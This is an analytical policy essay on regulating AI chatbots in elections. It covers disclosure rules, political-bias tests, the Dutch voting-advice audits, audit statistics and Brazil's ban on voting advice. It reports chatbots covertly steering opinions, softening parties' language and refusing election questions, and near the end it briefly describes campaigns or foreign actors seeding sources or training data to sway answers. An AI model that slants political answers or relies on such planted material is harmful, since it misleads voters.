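Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For evident satire, the disclosure must not spoil the work. This rule addresses part of Mendez's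 complaint about California's law.

These duties have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The law firm Cobalt says that providers do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August, and that the European Commission published guidelines in July alongside a voluntary code of practice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

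The full rules had been in force for only three days by 5 December, so nobody knows yet how well they work. An American version would have the advantage over the state laws that a hidden mark would not spoil a joke. A court might still treat the mark as compelled speech, but it could not find that the mark drowns out the message.

### Who paid for the answer

Most American proposals concern whether AI made the content, while sponsor identification discloses who is behind it. For a chatbot, sponsor identification is simplest for an advertisement beside an answer, because the provider knows the buyer and can print the name, as a station does under section 317. Like a station, though, the provider may sell to a group whose name hides its donors. A reasonable minimum would be to ask the buyer who is behind the advertisement, as stations must do for possible foreign sponsors.

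Payment that changes the answer itself is more serious. Suppose the Lakeside Families Fund paid a provider to mention Jane Roe's Medicare vote whenever a user asked about her. The user would see one continuous answer, possibly all true, and a "sponsored" notice at the bottom would not show which sentences the fund had bought. Listeners were in a similar position when disc jockeys secretly took money to play records. To disclose the arrangement properly, the provider would have to mark the purchased passage and name the buyer next to it. Refusing such deals for election questions would be easier.

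An AI model's answer can be slanted without anyone paying for it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature on X that asks Grok to explain a post. On abortion, the context Grok supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. The paper traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model, which was possible because X had published how the feature works. No sponsor was involved, so a rule like section 317 would not apply.

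The same researchers also found slant that nobody had requested. They asked nine models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning, but the models still shifted the opinions, for example towards gun control. Only outside testing would detect this.

In a third arrangement, a campaign runs its own bot. The FEC already requires political committees to put a disclaimer on their public websites, which would identify whoever runs a chatbot there. Other groups generally need one only for certain paid messages on someone else's site or app. If Lakeside is a nonprofit and not a political committee, it could put an "Ask about Medicare" bot on its own website, with a system prompt that steers every conversation against Roe, and the FEC's online advertising rules would not require a notice. Even a notice naming Lakeside would omit the most important fact, that the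 bot is instructed to oppose Roe.

### Lin's proposal for persuasive chatbots

Hause Lin, who led the 2025 experiments on chatbots and candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, wants to close this gap in Canadian law. Lin's brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, *Governing AI Persuasion*, cites the Canadian results. About one in eleven voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated preference to him, and one in thirteen who talked to a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre switched to Poilievre.

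The Canada Elections Act requires partisan advertisements to state who authorised them, but only during regulated periods. Online messages count as advertising only if they have a "placement cost", a charge for space or access to an audience. A party's bot on its own website has no placement cost, so its messages don't need the notice. The party must still report what it spends on the bot during an election as a campaign expense, which counts towards its legal spending limit.

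Lin would make most of the changes by reinterpreting existing rules. If a party paid another website to host its chatbot, or paid a platform to promote it, the bot would count as advertising. Campaigns would itemise development, computing and moderation costs in their reports. New legislation would require partisan bots to show a constant notice, all year round, saying that they are AI and naming their sponsors. During regulated periods, sponsors would also keep a record of what the bot may promote or oppose and which claims it must avoid, and would give that record to election officials on request.

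This rightly puts the duty on the organisation that chose the bot's purpose, and it avoids storing voters' conversations. Lin's suggestion that the computing cost of each message resembles a placement cost is less convincing, because that money pays for writing the reply, not for an audience. By Lin's reasoning, a party's spending on its own website would be advertising too.

Canadian courts have upheld campaign spending limits, but the US Supreme Court struck them down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), so counting chatbot costs towards a cap would achieve nothing there. The Supreme Court has, however, upheld requirements to disclose who paid for campaign advertisements under exacting scrutiny, including in *Citizens United* (2010), which struck down limits on corporate election spending.

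The wider parts of Lin's plan would face the objections that defeated California's law. The plan would cover systems that promote or oppose a party "directly or indirectly", and an issue group could not easily tell whether its Medicare bot was covered. Lin sensibly exempts news organisations, academic research and individual voters' non-commercial use, but Mendez counted California's different treatment of speakers against its law. An official who could demand a critic's instructions to a chatbot would learn a good deal about the critic's strategy. The Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphleteers in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a volunteer who builds a small bot for a candidate could claim similar protection.

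A rule limited to registered campaigns and groups that spend above a set amount would avoid much of this, but it would miss operators who hide or work from abroad. Providers could reach some of those operators by requiring any political bot built on their models to name its sponsor, and closing the accounts of operators who refuse. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private contracts, so providers could do this without a new law. They couldn't enforce the requirement on someone running a downloaded model, and Lin notes that open models can also be highly persuasive.

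## Equal access and even-handed answers from AI providers

Labeling a campaign's chatbot lets voters know who is behind it but does nothing for rival candidates. When a candidate appears on a broadcast station, rivals can claim equal time, but chatbot answers rarely include anything like a candidate's appearance. If a voter asks ChatGPT about Jane Roe, the imaginary Senate candidate, it gives a description that Roe neither wrote nor approved. Such descriptions are closer to what the fairness doctrine covered, which ordinarily gave rivals no personal right to reply.

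"Equal time" for AI could cover the advertisements and bots that campaigns place with a provider, the campaigns' own use of AI tools, or a chatbot's answers about candidates. The broadcast rule fits advertisements best and chatbot answers worst, although the answers probably reach far more voters.

### Advertisements and official bots

If a provider accepted political advertising and showed Roe's video below answers about health care, her face and voice would appear on its service much as they would on a television station. Her opponent could reasonably demand the chance to buy the same placement on the same terms. If the provider listed an official "Ask Jane Roe" bot in its directory, it would have to list the opponent's bot too.

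Comparable access is harder to define for online advertising than for broadcasting. A station sells a slot that airs at a known time to everyone watching. Online platforms usually auction their advertising, so the price depends on who the user is and who else is bidding, and two campaigns with the same budget can reach very different numbers of people. A workable rule would give candidates for the same office the same eligibility, targeting options and auction terms, without guaranteeing equal audiences.

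The equal opportunities rule would not affect OpenAI's ban on political advertising, because a provider that refuses everyone treats everyone alike. The reasonable access rule would affect it, because under *CBS v. FCC* a station cannot have a blanket policy even against half-hour slots. If Congress applied that duty to AI providers, OpenAI and Microsoft would have to drop their bans for federal candidates. The duty would not cover state and local candidates, parties or outside groups.

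The best argument for requiring AI providers to sell political advertising is that some voters may come to rely on chatbots for most of their political information, and a little-known candidate may have no other way to reach them. But candidates can advertise on television, on most social media and by post. Advertising inside a conversation also carries risks that a television spot does not. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, warns that companies offering free chatbots have an incentive to steer users towards conversations that suit advertisers, and could put sponsored political content in the answers. Requiring providers to sell political advertising now would create that risk when few candidates lack other ways to reach voters.

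### Campaigns as customers

Campaigns also use AI models to write speeches, translate leaflets and draft replies to voters. A provider that closed Roe's account for sending mass messages but ignored the same conduct by her opponent would be like a station that gives only one candidate access. OpenAI bars campaign messages at scale, while Anthropic permits campaign content that is not deceptive. The companies' rules can differ, but equal treatment requires each company to apply its own rule to every campaign. A public count of account closures would help outsiders check this.

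Campaign finance law already prevents some favouritism. A corporation may not give a federal candidate services below their normal price, so a provider that liked Roe could not offer her campaign a free subscription.

Equal accounts do little good, however, if the model writes a persuasive speech for one side and a weak one for the other. Tests of political even-handedness measure this kind of difference.

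### How the companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same task from opposing sides, such as help arguing for a Democratic health care policy and for a Republican one. Another model grades the two answers by comparing their depth, engagement and evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the score is low. The grader also records refusals, since a model could treat both sides equally by helping neither.

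The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Llama 4 refused most often, 9 percent of the time, while the Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent of the time and Grok almost never refused. In April 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

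Anthropic had an interest in these results, but its models did not come first, and it published the prompts so that others could repeat the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, including the grading of Claude's own answers. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 percent of the pairs it also graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The two models could still share a bias. They also applied the standard differently in places. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

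The scores are less comparable across companies than they appear. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own website, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. GPT-5's score may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT is. The test also covers mainly American issues and evaluates only one answer at a time. The scores do not apply to every product built on Claude, because Anthropic lets developers give the model their own slant.

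OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, while the most conservative version includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". A grader then scores each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, based on whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents a political opinion as the model's own, covers only one side or refuses without good reason.

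OpenAI's older models had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Emotional wording caused most of the bias, and strongly liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. The total includes answers about recipes and computer code, so this figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased.

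OpenAI left web search out of the test, although chatbots often search the web to answer election questions. Both companies also tested policy topics rather than particular election races. A model could write equally good essays for and against a Medicare bill and still misstate Roe's vote on it.

Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two colleagues had users, rather than an AI grader, judge whether models' answers were slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced answers that more users trusted. Users' judgments are useful to a company that wants the public's confidence, but they would be a risky legal standard because users may also see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

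### The Dutch voting-advice tests

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked how each voter should vote. It compared the results with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match a voter's answers on about thirty questions to the parties' positions.

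In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, according to *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 percent. Each party had the same number of profiles, and Erikson counted 15 parties, so perfect matching would have put those two first in about 13 percent of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile matched the party's views exactly.

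The parties in the middle and the smaller parties on each side lost out, but a check for left-right bias could have missed this. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA, which is not far from even.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a model tends to pick a party that looks like a safe choice for the voter's side of the spectrum. The chatbots' two favourites were also the parties that forecasters expected to win the most seats. But prominence cannot fully explain the recommendations, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with little press coverage, surprisingly often.

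The Dutch authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked providers to stop their products from giving it. Erikson describes the authority's later study of the March 2026 municipal elections, in which it found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones. American general elections usually have two main candidates, so the same error would do less damage there. Crowded primaries are closer to the Dutch case, as was California's 2026 race for governor, which had 61 candidates.

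Other researchers have tried to build tools that are better than a general chatbot and more flexible than a questionnaire. Before Germany's 2025 election, Michel Schimpf's team launched Wahl.Chat, which answers questions from party manifestos and tells the user when a party has no stated position. At Tilburg University, Naomi Kamoen helped develop a chatbot that explains difficult terms using answers written by researchers. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University found that people without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot for this purpose and to feel better informed afterwards. A ban on voting advice would have to be narrow to allow these tools.

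### Thin evidence and unequal treatment

Chatbots often have little good information about a minor party or a local candidate. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested what models do in that situation. They gave three models source text containing parties' official positions from the German and Dutch voting websites for the 2025 national elections, then asked for a named party's position on an issue. They made the source text worse by removing the relevant passage, making it vague or adding a passage that contradicted it. In two easier versions, they added irrelevant passages or swapped in an opposing party's position.

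The researchers scored each answer on whether it was faithful to the text, free of slant and no more certain than the text allowed. In the German test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.8 percent overall, GPT-5.4 scored 91.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash scored 86.6. The answers scored highest on avoiding slant, with an average of 98 percent. The models averaged 97 percent overall when the text was clear, 86 when it was missing, 85 when it was vague and 80 when it contained a contradiction.

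When the text was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually flagged the missing information, then answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time for Claude and 79 percent for Qwen. The researchers count them as failures, which is debatable, because a voter might prefer a clearly marked answer from memory to none. But such an answer can be out of date, and the voter has no way to check it.

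The models treated the German parties almost equally when the evidence was clear, with scores between 94 and 99 percent. The gaps grew as the evidence got worse. When the text was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the other parties, mainly because it answered from memory more often. An audit limited to well-documented positions would therefore miss much of the unequal treatment.

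The researchers also found that models softened parties' language, especially that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. When they replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's result improved most, so the models were reacting partly to the name. A station may not censor what a candidate says, but a chatbot that summarises a radical party in moderate words can make it sound like its rivals. This finding is the least certain, because three other AI models did the grading, no people checked their grades, and the three disagreed most about softening.

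### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot refuses questions about Roe's opponent more often than questions about Roe. The auditor writes a list of questions, asks each one about both candidates and counts the refusals. Unknown to the auditor, the chatbot refuses 10 percent of the questions about Roe and 15 percent of those about her opponent.

With 100 answers about each candidate, the auditor would expect 10 refusals for Roe and 15 for her opponent, but chance often produces a gap that large between candidates whom a chatbot treats alike. The auditor must choose how often to accept a mistake. At a significance level of 5 percent, the audit will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty when there is none. With power of 80 percent, it will detect a real gap of this size four times in five. The number of answers needed for each candidate is then:

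n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. The middle part measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the gap. The audit needs about 1,360 answers in total. At the price Sarah Cen's team paid in 2024, they would cost under $5.

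Detecting a smaller gap takes far more answers, about 3,800 for each candidate to tell 10 percent from 12 percent. An audit of many races also has to allow for false alarms. If a chatbot treated the candidates equally in all of 100 races, about five races would still show a significant difference by chance. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across all 100 races near 5 percent would raise the number of answers needed from 680 to about 1,600.

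The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the auditor asks 34 questions twenty times each, the answers to each question will resemble one another, so the 680 answers will contain less information than answers to 680 different questions. Asking the same questions about both candidates reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A significant gap would not prove political bias, because a filter against violent content might block questions about Roe's opponent if prosecutors had charged him with assault. The auditor could investigate by repeating the questions with invented names, as Peters and colleagues did with party labels. If the gap disappeared, the model was probably reacting to who the candidate was.

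### What equal treatment would mean

An audit needs a standard, and "equal" could mean identical, proportional or accurate treatment. Identical treatment works well for some parts of a chatbot's answer, such as a list of candidates, which can include everyone on the ballot, in random order, with a link to each campaign's website. It works badly for length, because a hundred words on each of California's 61 candidates would make a 6,100-word answer, which few voters would finish.

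Proportional treatment gives more space to candidates with more support, but support is hard to measure. Polls change, and little-known candidates do badly in them. The Dutch chatbots seldom recommended the centrist party D66, which won the most votes a week after the authority published its findings. A chatbot that follows the polls can also reinforce them. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study of seven chatbots by Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro before Brazil's general election in October, found that few of them ever named Samara Martins, Hertz Dias or Rui Costa Pimenta, who were far behind in the presidential polls.

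Accurate treatment means holding every claim to the same standard, whoever it helps. If a court has convicted Roe of fraud and her opponent has a clean record, an accurate answer about their legal histories will look worse for Roe. A rule requiring equally favourable answers would make the chatbot mislead the voter. But accuracy does not determine which facts to include, and a chatbot could be accurate in every sentence while mentioning only one candidate's failures.

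A sensible standard would combine these approaches. The chatbot would list every candidate and apply the same refusal rules and standard of evidence to each, but the length of its answers could vary with the question and the available facts. When it finds almost nothing about a minor candidate, it should say so and link to the campaign. Including minor candidates is much easier for a chatbot than for a broadcaster, because adding a name to a list takes one line, while airtime uses up part of a station's day.

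### Campaigns that want a different answer

Even without a rule, candidates can try to influence what chatbots say. Some already publish material in a form that chatbots can easily find, and the Brazilian study suggests other methods. In May 2026 Meta AI's answer about the race for governor of Bahia had a section on social media discussion that repeated supporters' slogans. Its answers cited Instagram and Facebook profiles. Perplexity cited Polymarket, a betting site, as evidence of who was ahead. A campaign with enough volunteers could fill a section like Meta AI's with its own slogans, and a rich supporter could move a thinly traded betting market. Erikson also warns that foreign governments could plant false material in the data that models learn from.

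Providers will never be able to separate all of this from ordinary campaigning, since a good policy page is also an attempt to influence the answer. They can make answers harder to influence by preferring official records for facts and showing users where a claim came from.

A candidate who has been described falsely has a stronger claim than one who wants a kinder description. In the same Brazilian study, DeepSeek placed Ronaldo Caiado, a presidential contender, in a party he had left. A right to have such errors corrected would be narrower than a right to equal time. Roe's campaign would send the provider the question, the wrong answer and an official record, such as a Senate roll call. The provider would ask its chatbot the question twenty times to see how often the mistake occurred. If the record supported Roe, the provider would correct the answer within a few days and publish the complaint,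 the evidence and the change.

A model writes each answer afresh, so the provider cannot edit a sentence as a newspaper can on its website. It could add the right fact to the sources or instructions that the chatbot uses, then run the test again. This would work for a wrong party, vote or date, but not for a complaint that a chatbot had called Roe "moderate". The procedure should exclude judgements of that kind, because otherwise campaigns would send in their talking points.

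The FCC's old personal-attack rule gave people a right to answer criticism on the air, while this procedure would cover only checkable facts. Brazil already requires something similar for a different purpose. Its new election rules, Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), make internet companies provide a dedicated channel through which candidates and parties can report certain kinds of illegal content. Larger campaigns would probably file more requests, but minor candidates might gain more, because chatbots have fewer sources about them. A US company could already set up such a procedure voluntarily. A law requiring one would raise the same First Amendment problem as Florida's right-of-reply law, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Tornillo*.

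### Neutrality by government order

The Trump administration has used purchasing and consumer protection to address political slant in AI. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets neutrality conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. The ideas it objects to include "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism." The case for the order is that taxpayers should not pay for tools that push a political agenda on civil servants. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign on technology and free expression and are critical of the order, wrote that such conditions may well be lawful for models that the government buys for itself.

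The order can still affect models that everyone uses, because a company is unlikely to give its models a different political slant for each customer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The order does not explain why Anthropic began testing its models for political bias, since it had been doing so since at least February 2025, before the order.

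A second executive order, in December 2025, directed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to issue a policy on AI. In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. As the three groups describe it, the FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly trains its model to serve an ideological aim. The FTC's example is correcting "historical injustices" in the facts. The company could avoid liability by changing the model or prominently disclosing its aim. At the end of July the statement was still a draft, and all three groups urged the FTC to withdraw it.

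Bilal Sayyed, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom and a former FTC official, agrees that consumers should know when a company has designed a system to pursue aims other than those it told them about. But he objects that the FTC presumes a promise no company made and would require disclosure of one set of viewpoints but not another. His colleague Berin Szóka argues that the agency cannot police an AI model's objectivity, just as it cannot police a cable channel's claim to be fair, because nobody can verify such claims.

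Szóka is right about vague slogans, but an agency can check some of the claims AI companies now make. If a company announced that its model had scored 95 percent on a published test of 1,350 pairs but had never run the test, the FTC could prove the deception without deciding which answers were fair. The draft goes much further, since officials would have to judge whether a model's treatment of history or race was accurate. As the three groups point out, a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines. The draft also puts pressure on companies before anyone enforces it, much as an open inquiry changed the guest list of *The View*.

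### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil has gone further by regulating the answers themselves. Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the Superior Electoral Court approved new AI rules on 2 March 2026 for that October's general election. The court's resolution forbids AI providers to rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, and forbids their systems to express an electoral preference, directly or indirectly. Both prohibitions apply even when a user asks for advice.

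The Dutch results are the best argument for banning voting advice from chatbots, since they show chatbots confidently sending voters to the wrong party. Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help with improvised weapons. Erikson thinks Brazil's ban is too broad. Conventional voting websites mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can explain an issue at the level a less informed voter needs. Erikson would allow the advice but require companies to adopt election policies that independent auditors could check.

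The Rio institute's study gives an early measure of compliance. Researchers asked seven chatbots questions such as "Who should I vote for?" in March, before the ban took effect, and again in May.

| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | Answers that ranked candidates, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
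| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The average rose from 66 to 78 percent, the opposite of what the court intended. All of the increase came from Meta AI, which had refused election questions in March and moved to a new model in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77 to 74 percent. The researchers asked only about a dozen questions and recorded one answer to each, so a ten-point change in one chatbot's result may reflect a single answer.

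They also counted a ranking by any criterion as a violation, because no court had yet interpreted the rule. In May, Claude declined to choose the best presidential candidate, then described the contenders, beginning with the leader in the polls. Newspapers regularly do the same during campaigns. If the rule forbids that, a provider would struggle to answer even a simple question about who is running. On 27 July, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) set out requirements for companies' compliance plans. These requirements cover generative AI, so the May results show how chatbots behaved before the companies had to explain their compliance.

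### Whether an AI answer is speech

An American version of Brazil's ban, or of the fairness doctrine, would have to survive the First Amendment. *Red Lion* would not support such a rule, because that decision rests on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". But the Court returned both cases to the lower courts without a final ruling on the laws.

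In *Moody*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether an AI model's answers are the company's expression. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, emphasises that the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself once it hands decisions about content to an AI. Judge Anne Conway drew on Barrett's opinion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's suit over her son's suicide, when she declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case later settled without a final answer, and Conway's ruling does not bind other courts.

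*AI + 1A*, a TechFreedom paper by Barthold (2026), takes the opposite side, calling Conway's reasoning wrong and giving two grounds for First Amendment protection. The first is editorial control, because a company chooses its model's training data, its objectives and the limits on its output. The second is the public's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the readers' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign publisher had any.

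The editorial argument is stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic has published the traits it trains into Claude, including the aim that nobody should be able to identify it as liberal or conservative. That is a deliberate choice about political expression, and it looks much like an editor's policy. The argument would be weaker for a company that had made no such choice and described its model's political answers as an unpredictable by-product of the data.

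The argument from the right to receive information is harder for a regulator to answer, because that right does not depend on what the company intended. A balance rule would fail even under Thayer's narrower view of protection, because officials enforcing it would have to read the answers and judge their political content. A ban on voting advice would be even more vulnerable than a balance rule if, like Brazil's, it covered advice that voters had asked for.
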